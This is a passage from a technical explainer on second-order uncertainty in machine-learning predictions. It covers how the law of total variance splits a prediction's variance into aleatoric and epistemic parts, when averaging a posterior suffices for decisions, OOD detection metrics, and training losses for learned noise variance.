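# Second-order uncertainty and the law of total variance in machine-learning predictions

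## What a second-order prediction says that a single variance does not

Machine-learning models commonly express predictions as probabilities. A classifier that reads chest X-rays might return a probability of 0.7 for pneumonia, and a model that forecasts the height of a river returns a distribution over heights. Each of these is a first-order prediction, a single distribution over the outcomes for one input. A second-order prediction, usually written Q, is a probability distribution over first-order predictions. In the X-ray example, it would give some weight to "the probability of pneumonia is 0.7", some to "it is 0.4", and so on.

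The extra level exists because a prediction can be uncertain for different reasons. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare guessing whether a coin will land heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone may put the chance at one half in both cases, but a dictionary settles the meaning of the word, while nothing comparable settles the toss in advance. Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is the part that would remain for someone who knew the correct first-order prediction, as with the coin. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) comes from not knowing which first-order prediction is correct. Total uncertainty (TU) is the uncertainty of the prediction obtained by averaging over Q, and variance is a common way to measure it.

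### Two inputs with the same average

Suppose a yes/no classifier consists of four equally weighted models, trained separately on the same task. On input A, all four output a probability of 0.5 for "yes". On input B, two output 0.9 and two output 0.1.

The builder averages the four predictions into one. This average over Q is called the posterior predictive distribution, and here it gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 on both inputs. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, a prediction that gives "yes" probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the variance of the averaged prediction (the first-order Bayesian variance) is 0.25 on both inputs. Entropy, like any other summary computed from the average alone, is also the same for A and B.

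| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" from each model | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the averaged prediction | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average after one observed label "yes" | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Probability that two labels are both "yes" | 0.25 | 0.41 |

Q puts all its weight on 0.5 for A, but half on 0.9 and half on 0.1 for B. This spread accounts for 0.16 of B's total variance of 0.25.

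A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over hypotheses h and updates it on the training data D to a posterior p(h | D). Each hypothesis gives some probability of "yes" for the input. Weighting these probabilities by the posterior of their hypotheses gives a distribution over probabilities, which is Q. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write this distribution out explicitly, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) likewise treats the posterior as a second-order probability. The shape of Q is lost only at the next step, when one integrates over the posterior to get a single probability, so the loss is not a defect of Bayesian methods. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, a coin that is certainly fair and a coin of unknown bias (every bias equally probable) both get a probability of 1/2.

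Epistemic uncertainty seems to be smoothed out when a Bayesian posterior is averaged, not when it is inferred, since the full posterior is available before the averaging. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) blames Bayesian inference itself, on the grounds that it averages over models and collapses them into one estimate. This criticism is more accurate as a description of practice. According to *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), even models that represent second-order beliefs internally are typically averaged down to one distribution when a decision is due. The relevant contrast is therefore between the average and the full shape of the same posterior.

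A single conventional network, by contrast, commits to one hypothesis and so has no Q to discard. A set of networks does supply a Q, but Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale (2026), in *Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification*, caution that ordinary ensemble training is not by itself exact posterior inference. The equal weights in the four-model example are likewise a convention rather than the result of such inference.

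### When the average is enough

For a single decision judged by its expected loss, A and B call for the same action. Let L(a, y) be the loss from action a when the outcome is y, let pᵢ(y) be the probability from model i, and let Qᵢ be that model's weight. The expected loss of the action is

Σᵢ Qᵢ Σ_y pᵢ(y) L(a, y) = Σ_y [Σᵢ Qᵢ pᵢ(y)] L(a, y).

The bracket on the right is the average prediction, and the individual pᵢ appear nowhere else. In *Higher Order Probabilities*, Kyburg (2013, dating from 1987) uses this exchange of sums to argue that second-order probabilities "have nothing to contribute conceptually" to the representation of uncertainty. The same arithmetic appears in recent work on decisions. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) shows that, for a risk-neutral decision maker, the posterior predictive distribution takes exactly the place of the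 true probabilities, and *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) derives the same reduction.

An option to abstain at a fixed loss does not change this. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and 0.3 for abstaining. On A, either answer has an expected loss of 0.5. On B, "yes" has an expected loss of 0.1 if the models at 0.9 are right and 0.9 if the models at 0.1 are right, which also averages to 0.5. Abstaining is therefore better by 0.2 on both inputs. Kyburg's own example has this form, since it offers a choice between an even-money bet on the tenth roll of a possibly loaded die and no bet.

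Hüllermeier and Waegeman nevertheless list the option to abstain among the cases where the source of uncertainty matters. They are right if what follows an abstention differs between A and B, but then the loss from abstaining is no longer fixed. A specialist who receives B may know something the models don't, while on A, if the four models are correct, a specialist with the same information can do no better than a coin toss.

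Changing the loss can also make the source of uncertainty matter. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) replaces expected loss with expected regret, the gap between the predictor's loss and that of an ideal predictor that knows the true parameters. On A, the ideal predictor also errs half the time, so the regret is zero. On B, the ideal predictor errs with probability 0.1 and the averaged predictor with probability 0.5, so the regret is 0.4. With an abstention penalty of 0.3, this rule abstains on B and answers A, where it will be wrong half the time. The rule is sensible for finding avoidable errors but poor for protecting someone who is harmed by errors of any origin. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes risk (expected loss) from regret, and notes that under squared loss the expected regret equals the variance of the models' mean predictions.

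Even when only the average matters, computing it requires Q or samples from Q. A builder who deployed just one of the four models might pick one that outputs 0.9 on B. The system would then answer "yes" because the expected loss appears to be 0.1, below the loss of 0.3 for abstaining. Under the averaged prediction, the expected loss of answering "yes" is 0.5, so abstaining would be better. The *Lecture Notes* warn more generally that acting on a single point estimate of the parameters discards the epistemic uncertainty and risks worse results on new data than expected.

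### When the average is not enough

The case for keeping Q is clearest when one can gather data before deciding. Suppose a second annotator can label the input. On A, all four models gave the label the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged and the prediction stays the same. On B, a "yes" raises the combined weight of the two models at 0.9 from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, and the new average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. By symmetry, a "no" lowers the average to 0.18. Either way, the expected loss of the better answer falls from 0.5 to 0.18. If abstaining carries a loss of 0.3, the label is worth up to 0.12 on B and nothing on A. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* that an engineer who finds only aleatoric uncertainty can stop collecting data.

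In practice, the new labels usually belong to inputs other than B, so how useful they are depends on how the models' predictions on those inputs correlate with their predictions on B.

Kyburg grants that second-order probabilities reflect a willingness to revise first-order ones given new evidence. But he claims that a joint distribution over models and outcomes serves the same purpose without a separate notion of higher-order probability, and he concedes that looking only at the marginals of that distribution may lose information. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013) goes further, holding that information about the accuracy of a probability is already built into the model that supplies it. Both positions are compatible with keeping Q, because the four-model classifier contains information that is missing from the 0.5 it outputs.

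Repeated outcomes also distinguish A from B. If two labels of the same input are independent given the correct first-order prediction, then on A both are "yes" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. On B the probability is 0.9² = 0.81 under two of the models and 0.1² = 0.01 under the other two, which averages to 0.41. The excess over 0.25 is 0.16, exactly the variance of the models' probabilities, which is why pairs of labels can later serve as a test of Q. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, use the example of a drawing that a network classifies as rabbit or duck with equal probability. One person's label doesn't help predict the next person's if people are split over the drawing, but it determines the next label if the network only lacks training data.

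The effect grows with the number of outcomes. Suppose the system answers "yes" on ten cases of the same kind. The expected number of errors is five whether the cases resemble A or B, but the chance of eight or more errors is about 5% for A and about 46% for B, because on cases like B the answer is either mostly right or mostly wrong. The average is enough to assess the harm if harm adds up case by case, but not if eight errors would ruin the user and five would not.

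Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) construct a recommendation problem with the same structure in *From Predictions to Decisions*. A service must suggest two films to a user of unknown type and succeeds if the user enjoys at least one. Two of the available films each have a 0.62 chance of pleasing the user. Two others each have only a 0.5 chance, but one pleases practically everyone of one type and the other practically everyone of the opposite type. Ranking films by their individual chances selects the 0.62 pair, and more than 10% of users then like neither film. The 0.5 pair almost always succeeds.

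When a decision's reward depends on one label, a good predictive distribution for that label is enough. Some of this literature is therefore too broad in its claims. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), for example, asserts that good predictions of single labels are not enough for decision making. Osband and colleagues prove that there exists a decision problem, with a reward that depends on several labels, in which a model with small error on single labels leads to actions no better than random guessing. Wen and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, an action chosen with an approximate predictive distribution falls short of the best available expected reward by at most √(2d), where d is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another) between the exact and the approximate distribution of the labels on which the reward depends.

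The average is also not enough when the decision maker distrusts the probabilities in Q, for example because they see no reason to give models at 0.9 and models at 0.1 equal weight. One response is to drop the weights, keep only the set of first-order predictions held to be possible (a credal set), and judge each action by its worst case over that set. Suppose the loss for abstaining is raised to 0.6 and the system must choose "yes", "no" or abstention without randomising. If it minimises expected loss, it answers on both inputs, since 0.5 is less than 0.6. Under the worst-case rule, it still answers on A but abstains on B, where either answer could have an expected loss of 0.9.

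The caution here comes from the change of decision rule. Q on its own is no safer than a first-order prediction. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) asks why the probability of a distribution should be certain when the distribution itself is not, and observes that a small error in a higher-order probability can change a decision just as a small error in an ordinary one can. So a builder who has no grounds for the weights in Q also has no grounds for the average taken with those weights.

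### Inputs unlike the training data

Much of the practical interest in Q comes from the hope that it can help detect unfamiliar inputs. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another source, such as a photograph of a plant given to a classifier of chest X-rays. Training pushes the four models towards similar outputs where there is data. Elsewhere, little constrains them to agree, so their outputs may scatter as they do on B, and a high EU could then flag the input as OOD. TU would also flag A, which may be an ordinary input with a noisy label. However, the models' outputs are not guaranteed to scatter on OOD inputs. If all four output 0.99 for "yes" on the plant, EU is zero.

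The standard evaluation treats OOD detection as a two-class problem, as Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) describe in their paper on *probly*, a software package for uncertainty methods. One computes the EU of in-distribution and OOD inputs and checks how well it separates the two groups. The usual summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. Chance level is 0.5. If three in-distribution inputs score 0.00, 0.02 and 0.16 and two OOD inputs score 0.10 and 0.20, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

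The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass as normal when the threshold is set so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, so lower values are better. If the threshold lets through 950 of 1,000 in-distribution inputs and 300 of 1,000 OOD inputs, FPR@95 is 0.30.

### Where aleatoric uncertainty ends

Whether an input's uncertainty comes from noise, as with A, or from ignorance, as with B, depends on the choice of input features and model class. Suppose A is a patient's record without a blood test, and half of the patients with such a record have the disease. Four good models all output 0.5, and more records of the same kind will not change that. Adding the blood test to the record may remove most of the uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show the same thing with two classes that overlap on one feature and separate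 cleanly once a second is added. The extra feature lowers AU, but it also gives the models more to learn, so EU goes up until more data arrives.

Chau and colleagues give a starker example, a list of numbers that begins 116, 304, 194, 341 and looks random. Each number after the first is the previous one times 237, modulo 971. The list is noise to a model class that cannot express this rule, but someone who has found the rule has no uncertainty left about the next number.

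The choice of model class also affects how far the four models agree. On the same training data, all the straight-line boundaries that fit may put a new input on the same side, while curved boundaries that fit equally well put it on different sides. Restricting the class to straight lines then removes the disagreement without adding any knowledge. Q represents doubt about which model in the class is best, but not doubt about the class itself, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman call very difficult to capture, let alone quantify.

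Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, accordingly call the split "a modeling convention rather than a property intrinsic to the data". Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct quantities, including the noise in the training data and the uncertainty a model would retain after unlimited data. They add that AU computed from a finite training set is only an estimate of that retained uncertainty, and can be badly off. A builder therefore needs to state the features and model class alongside any AU figure, and to read "irreducible" as irreducible with those two held fixed.

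Work on such a system starts with computing the split, because this is simple arithmetic for any given Q. The law of total variance divides the variance of the averaged prediction into the average of the models' variances and the variance of their means, which is the epistemic part. The next step is to obtain Q, either from several models or from a single network that outputs one. Q then has to be tested, because the arithmetic also works on a meaningless spread of outputs. There is reason to use the epistemic part only after this test, for instance to hold back an input that looks unlike the training data.

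## Splitting the variance of a numerical prediction

A model that predicts a number, such as tomorrow's river level, usually outputs a mean and a variance. When several such models give different predictions, the variance of their averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts, whatever the shape of the distributions.

Let Y be the outcome and M a model drawn from Q. The variance of any quantity is its average square minus the square of its average, so under a single model the average square of Y is Var(Y | M) + E[Y | M]². Averaging over the models gives

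E[Y²] = E[Var(Y | M)] + E[E[Y | M]²].

The mean of Y is the average of the models' means. Subtracting the square of that mean from both sides leaves Var(Y) on the left. On the right, the average square of the models' means becomes their variance. Hence

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M)] + Var(E[Y | M]).

The average variance, E[Var(Y | M)], is the aleatoric part, because it is the expected squared error that would remain if we knew the correct model. The variance of the means is the epistemic part, because it vanishes once only one model is left. Both interpretations assume that the correct model behaves like a draw from Q, but the equation holds without that assumption. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) also gives the law for several numbers at once, such as the levels at three gauges, with covariance matrices replacing the variances.

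### Three ways to reach a total of 6

Suppose five equally weighted models predict means of 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13, each with a variance of 4. The average variance is 4. The means average 11, so their variance is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2, and the total is 6. (Treating the five as a sample from a larger population would mean dividing by 4 instead, which gives 2.5, a correction that matters when models are few.)

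Five models that all predict 11 with a variance of 6 would have the same total variance of 6 as these models, and so would noise-free models whose means have a variance of 6. The three cases therefore cannot be distinguished from the total alone.

| Models | AU | EU | TU | Variance of the average of ten outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means 9 to 13, variance 4 each | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2.4 |
| All means 11, variance 6 each | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
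| No noise, means with variance 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The last column assumes ten outcomes of the same kind that are independent given the correct model. Averaging them divides the noise variance by ten but does not reduce the variance due to doubt about the model, so the variance of the average is EU + AU/10. A water manager who treats the variance of 6 as pure noise would expect the ten-day average to have a standard deviation of about 0.8, while the first set of models implies about 1.5.

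The split also shows which part of the variance more data would reduce. In *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance*, Dustin and Clarke (2024) give the example of a learner who estimates the mean of a normal distribution with known noise variance σ², starting from a normal prior with variance τ². After n observations, the epistemic part is 1/(n/σ² + 1/τ²). If both variances are 4, this equals 4/(n + 1), which falls to 2 after one observation, 0.4 after nine and 0.04 after ninety-nine, while the aleatoric part stays at 4.

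The split depends on the models supplying a sensible variance of their own. In the FDN experiments, every model has the same constant noise variance, so the aleatoric term cannot vary between inputs. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) describes a subtler case in which a network predicts quantiles (the levels that the outcome stays below with given probabilities). The network's training loss corresponds to a noise distribution whose variance depends only on which quantile the network is fitting. Using that variance in the law would give an aleatoric term unrelated to the noise in the data, so the paper computes the term from all the predicted quantiles.

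### What one holds fixed

To apply the law, one has to decide which sources of randomness belong to "the model". Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, use a network with three of them. The outcome is

y = f(x, z; W) + ε,

where x is the input, W the network's weights, ε ordinary measurement noise and z a latent variable, a random number that the network receives as an extra input. The latent variable stands for influences that nobody recorded. Because it passes through the network, it can produce noise that grows with x or has two peaks, which ε alone can't do. Bayesian fitting gives a distribution over W, and this supplies Q.

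Depeweg and colleagues compute the mean and variance of the prediction over z and ε for each fixed value of W. The epistemic term is the variance of these means over W, and the aleatoric term is the average of these variances over W. They draw z from its prior for a new input, because the training data give information only about the z of each training point.

Depeweg and colleagues choose to count the effect of unrecorded influences as aleatoric. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) applies the same law to a regressor that sees only part of a system's state, but it conditions on the full state and calls the variance due to the unseen part epistemic. As with the missing blood test earlier, the epistemic label suits a builder who could start recording what is missing. The aleatoric label is a better fit when the inputs are fixed.

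Their first application is active learning, in which the learner uses the entropy version of the split to choose which inputs to have labelled. After 150 rounds, choosing inputs by epistemic uncertainty (EU) gave a better test log-likelihood than choosing by total uncertainty (TU) on a simulated system with irregular noise (1.18 against 0.57) and on data whose noise varied with the input (−1.79 against −1.92). On data with two-peaked noise the scores were nearly equal (−2.04 and −2.06), because EU and TU rose and fell together. These are toy problems with five repetitions each, but the pattern is expected, since choosing by EU can only help where EU and TU rank the inputs differently.

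### A risk criterion with two weights

The second application uses the variances directly. The task is to train a controller for an industrial system from logged data, by learning a model of the system and simulating the controller on it. Let c_t be the cost at step t. Depeweg and colleagues minimise

expected total cost + Σ_t √( β² · Var(E[c_t | W]) + γ² · E[Var(c_t | W)] ),

where β sets the aversion to epistemic risk and γ the aversion to noise. With β = γ the penalty reduces to a multiple of the ordinary standard deviation of each cost. Suppose the five models with means 9 to 13 describe the cost of one step. With β = 2 and γ = 0 the penalty is 2√2, or about 2.8, whereas five models that agree on 11 with a variance of 6 would incur no penalty. With both weights at 1, the penalty is √6 in either case.

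The epistemic penalty is justified because a controller tuned on a learned model may exploit the model's errors and then perform worse on the real system. If the true weights are a draw from the fitted distribution over W, the expected squared gap between the real and the predicted mean cost at a step is exactly Var(E[c_t | W]). The result depends on that assumption, and a distribution over W that is too narrow would make the gap look smaller than it is. An earlier version of the work, *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017), penalised only the epistemic part of the variance.

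In the 2018 experiments, the best weights for epistemic risk and noise differed between systems, whereas a penalty on total variance would have fixed the ratio between them. On a simulator of an industrial plant, a controller trained without a penalty had a high real cost and a large gap between predicted and real cost. The best trade-offs came from penalising epistemic risk alone, and also penalising noise made the results worse. On a wind-turbine simulator, the best trade-offs had a high noise weight of γ = 7.5, which the paper attributes to the effect of turbulence on cost.

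Without a correction, estimating the terms by simulation counts some of the aleatoric variance as epistemic. The procedure draws M sets of weights, runs N simulations with each, and uses the variance of the M averages to estimate the epistemic term. Each average still contains some noise, which adds AU/N to the estimate. With the five models and ten runs per model, the estimate tends towards 2.4 instead of 2. Subtracting the average within-model variance divided by N removes the excess.

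A more serious leak can occur during fitting. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) shows that networks of this kind can shift explanatory power between W and z while fitting the training data equally well. In the paper's simplest case, the output depends on W(x + z). Replacing W with W/C and each z with (C − 1)x + Cz leaves this product unchanged for any non-zero C. The new values of z depend on x, although the model assumes they are independent noise. Fitting can still favour them because, for suitable C below 1, they are closer to zero on average and so have a higher prior probability.

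The errors appear on new inputs, where z is again drawn from its prior. With C = 0.8, the fitted slope is 25% too steep and the variance due to z is 56% too large. Yacoby and colleagues prove that the preference for such solutions persists as the data grow, at least for the single most probable combination of weights and latent values. As a remedy, they start from an ordinary fitted network with the latent values near zero, then constrain those values during training to be independent of x and distributed like the prior. This improved predictions and uncertainty estimates on synthetic and real data. Depeweg and colleagues themselves found that the split depended on the approximation used for fitting. Their preferred setting gave results similar to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, while other settings, including standard variational inference, did not.

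### More than two terms

The law also covers several uncertain choices at once. Let V₁ be one choice, such as an economic scenario, and V₂ another, such as the forecasting model to use within it. Conditioning on V₁ gives

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | V₁)] + Var(E[Y | V₁]).

The inner quantity Var(Y | V₁) is itself a variance, so the law applies to it again, this time with V₂:

Var(Y | V₁) = E[Var(Y | V₁, V₂) | V₁] + Var(E[Y | V₁, V₂] | V₁).

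Substituting this into the previous line gives three terms:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | V₁, V₂)] + E[Var(E[Y | V₁, V₂] | V₁)] + Var(E[Y | V₁]).

Each further choice adds one term, so K choices give K + 1 terms. The three-part splits that include "distributional" uncertainty also have this form. Dustin and Clarke's main example is David Draper's 1995 forecast of oil prices, which used 12 scenarios with 10 economic models in each. The total variance of 895 divides into 178 within the models, 363 between models in the same scenario, and 354 between scenarios. A forecaster who had committed to one scenario and one model would have counted only the within-model part, about a fifth of the total.

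The total variance, Var(Y), does not depend on how one conditions, because it is a property of the averaged prediction, which is the same however one groups the models. Dustin and Clarke call this a conservation law. With two choices, V₁ and V₂, they count five ways to split the total: conditioning on V₁ and then V₂, on V₂ and then V₁, on the pair together, on V₁ alone, or on V₂ alone.

The individual terms do depend on the order. Suppose the outcome is 10 + Wz plus noise of variance 1, where the weight W is 1 or 3 and the latent z is −1 or +1, with all four combinations equally likely. The total variance is again 6.

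| Order of conditioning | Term for W | Term for z | Remaining noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, then z | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| z, then W | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

If we condition on W first, the mean is 10 for both values of W, so W contributes nothing to the variance. If we condition on z first, W still moves the mean between 11 and 13 (or between 7 and 9, depending on z) and contributes 1. Uncertainty about the weight therefore accounts for either none of the variance or a sixth of it, so the "epistemic share" is undefined until we choose the order of conditioning.

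Depeweg and colleagues condition on the weights W first. This is the natural order for prediction, since data can reveal W in advance but nobody learns the z of a future outcome before it happens. If both W and z counted as epistemic, the order would not matter, because their terms add up to 5 either way. The epistemic share would then depend on the decision to count z as epistemic.

The total variance is also conserved only for a fixed set of models with fixed weights. Draper used six models to estimate the probability that an O-ring seal would fail at 31 °F in the 1986 *Challenger* launch. The variance of that probability was 0.0473, with 28.5% of it between models. Dustin and Clarke repeated the analysis with 24 models and different approximations, and got a variance of 0.116, with about 87% due to the choice of variables and link function (the function that turns a weighted sum into a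 probability). Almost all of that came from the variables. The link function contributed only 0.0017, so they suggest dropping it as a source of uncertainty.

The split also depends on the amount of data. In Dustin and Clarke (2021), *Testing for the Important Components of Predictive Variance*, five types of model predict the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. The variance between models was 262 out of a total of 398 (66%) with about 500 observations, and 7 out of 174 (4%) with all 21,263. Theory predicts a fall, but each figure is for a single material, and the material differs between the two, so the size of the fall may be partly due to the change of material.

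### Predictions with two peaks

Variance is a poor description of a prediction with two peaks. In a dataset from Depeweg and colleagues, the outcome is 10 sin(x) or 10 cos(x) with equal probability, plus noise of variance 1. At x = 0, the outcome is therefore near 0 or near 10, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 26. The variance correctly gives the expected squared error of predicting 5. But a normal distribution with this mean and variance would assign a 16% chance to outcomes between 4 and 6, when the true chance is about 3 in 100,000.

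The epistemic term can be zero here even when the models disagree. Suppose one model predicts the two peaks and another predicts a single broad peak with mean 5 and variance 26. The models disagree sharply about which values are likely, but their means are equal, so the variance of the means is zero. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) therefore calls the variance-based term an incomplete summary and uses mutual information instead, which depends on the whole shape of each model's prediction. The weight W in the table above shows the same weakness. Its epistemic term is zero, even though learning W would tell the user whether to expect swings of 1 or of 3.

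### Errors in the learned noise variance

So far each model's variance has been taken at face value. Networks usually learn it by minimising the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for one training point is

½ log v + (y − μ)²/(2v),

where μ and v are the predicted mean and variance. As *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) shows by differentiating this loss, the pull on the mean is (y − μ)/v, so a large predicted variance weakens it. Meanwhile v moves towards the squared error. Take a point that the mean misses by 3. With v = 1 the pull is 3, but once v has risen to 9 it is only 1/3. A miss of 10 ends up with a pull of 1/10. The worst-fitted points thus have the least influence on the mean, whereas under plain squared error they would have the most.

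Down-weighting is right for points that really are noisy, and *Halo* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting, reports that learning the variance can also improve the point forecasts. But down-weighting is a problem when the large variance comes from a poor fit. Stirn and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, describe a "rich-get-richer" dynamic in which the network accounts for its errors by predicting a larger variance instead of correcting them.

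When all the networks make the same error, the split counts it as aleatoric uncertainty (AU) instead of epistemic uncertainty (EU). Suppose the true noise variance is 1 and five networks all miss the true mean by 3 in the same direction. The best-fitting variance for each network is 1 + 9 = 10, so the split gives AU = 10, and EU = 0 because their means agree. Someone building the model would conclude that more data or training is useless, even though nine tenths of the AU comes from a correctable error.

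The best-known correction is β-NLL, a loss proposed by Seitzer and colleagues (2022) in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*. It multiplies each point's log-likelihood loss by v^β and treats this factor as a constant during differentiation. (This β is unrelated to the risk weight above.) The pull on the mean becomes (y − μ)/v^(1−β). For the point with an error of 3 and v = 9, the pull is 1/3 at β = 0 (the ordinary loss), 1 at β = 0.5, and 3 at β = 1, where the mean trains as it would under squared error. In their experiments, β = 0.5 generally gave the best balance between accuracy and likelihood. They advise monitoring training with the ordinary log-likelihood, and *Halo* likewise warns against using β-NLL values to compare different noise distributions.

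Stirn and colleagues separate the training of the mean and the variance more strictly. They train the mean on squared error and the variance on the likelihood, and they keep the variance's training from affecting the mean or the features that both share. Both corrections remain in use. *Halo* trains its Gaussian forecasts with β-NLL, *CAAL* (2026) compares its own method for atmospheric data with β-NLL and Stirn and colleagues' method, and *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025) uses β-NLL with β = 0.5 as a baseline.

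Neither method corrects a second fault, which biases the aleatoric term in the opposite direction. A flexible network partly memorises its training outcomes, so its errors are smaller on them than on new data, and a variance fitted to those errors is too low. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested β-NLL, with β = 1, and a looser version of Stirn and colleagues' loss, in which the variance still affects the shared features, on networks that infer a simulator's parameters from its output. β-NLL raised the test log-likelihood by about 0.9, less than a tenth of the improvement from the paper's own method, and the networks remained overconfident under both losses. They also remained overconfident when the paper's own method used errors on data that the mean had trained on. The comparison covers only one simulated problem and omits the recommended β = 0.5 and Stirn and colleagues'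 stricter separation, but both would still fit the variance to errors on the training data. A builder who wants a usable aleatoric term should therefore fit the variance to errors on held-out data, as well as protect the mean from the weighting problem.

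## Splitting the variance of a class prediction

A class label such as "cat" or "truck" is not a number, so it has no variance. Numbering the classes doesn't solve this. With cat as 1, dog as 2 and truck as 3, an even split between cat and dog has a variance of 0.25, while an even split between cat and truck has a variance of 1. Swapping the numbers for dog and truck would swap the two variances without changing the predictions.

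Sale and colleagues get around the problem by turning each class into a yes/no variable. Let Y_k be 1 if the label is class k and 0 otherwise, and let T_k be the probability of class k under a model drawn from Q. Under that model, Y_k has mean T_k and variance T_k(1 − T_k). The law of total variance then gives

Var(Y_k) = E[T_k(1 − T_k)] + Var(T_k).

The left side is the total uncertainty for class k, TU_k. The terms on the right are its aleatoric and epistemic parts, AU_k and EU_k. If m_k is the average of T_k over Q, then TU_k = m_k(1 − m_k), which depends only on the averaged prediction.

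On input A, all four models gave "yes" a probability of 0.5, so AU is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and EU is 0. On input B, two models gave it 0.9 and two gave it 0.1. Each prediction has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and lies 0.4 from the mean of 0.5, so AU is 0.09 and EU is 0.4² = 0.16. The label "no" has the same AU and EU on each input, because its probability is always one minus that of "yes".

| | AU | EU | TU |
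|---|---|---|---|
| Input A, one label | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Input B, one label | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Input A, sum of both labels | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Input B, sum of both labels | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

Summing over the classes gives one figure per input. The summed TU is 1 − Σ m_k², the probability that two labels drawn independently from the averaged prediction differ. The summed AU is the probability that two labels of the same input differ, if the correct model is a draw from Q and the labels are independent given that model. On B, the probability of two "yes" labels was 0.41 and, by symmetry, so was the probability of two "no" labels, so the probability that the labels differed was 0.18. The largest possible summed TU is 1 − 1/K for K classes, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten, so a threshold chosen for one task may make no sense for a task with a different number of classes.

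*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) derives the same split from squared-error loss, where EU_k is the reduction in expected loss from knowing T_k. Other losses give different splits, and logarithmic loss gives the entropy-based split.

### Which classes the doubt concerns

Because each class has its own split, a builder can see which classes the models disagree about. One handwritten digit that Sale and colleagues discuss has high AU and high EU overall, but the class-by-class figures show that the models largely agree on the probability of a 4 and disagree about 2 and 6. Sale and colleagues conclude that the AU for 4 is a good estimate, and suggest collecting more images of 2s and 6s. With only the overall figures, one would have to conclude that the AU estimate is unreliable, since the models disagree about the probabilities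 it depends on.

The paper shows its figures for this image in a chart. The invented probabilities below, for four hypothetical, equally weighted models, reproduce the pattern.

| Class | Models 1 and 2 | Models 3 and 4 | AU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.165 | 0.0225 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.165 | 0.0225 |

All four models give the digit an even chance of being a 4. They differ only in how they divide the remaining probability among the other classes. This kind of uncertainty always involves at least two classes, because the probabilities add up to 1 and one cannot change unless another does.

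The 2024 paper gives a medical example from a dataset of 501 scans of patients with lymphoma, melanoma or lung cancer and 513 scans without malignant lesions. For one image with several tumours, the melanoma class had low AU and almost no EU, while both were high for lung cancer and lymphoma. The paper suggests asking an expert to annotate more data for those two classes only, to save the expert's time.

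Both examples are single images chosen as illustrations. More data from the right classes will not necessarily help because, as with input B, new labels are useful only if they give information about the doubtful input. A thousand neatly written 2s and 6s might not reduce the models' disagreement over an untidy digit. Looking for images that resemble the doubtful one and could be either digit would be safer.

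### The closed form for a Dirichlet distribution

With several models, one computes the averages and variances directly from their outputs. Some single networks instead output a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over class probabilities with one positive parameter per class. Its precision s is the sum of the parameters, and the mean probability m_k of class k is that class's parameter divided by s.

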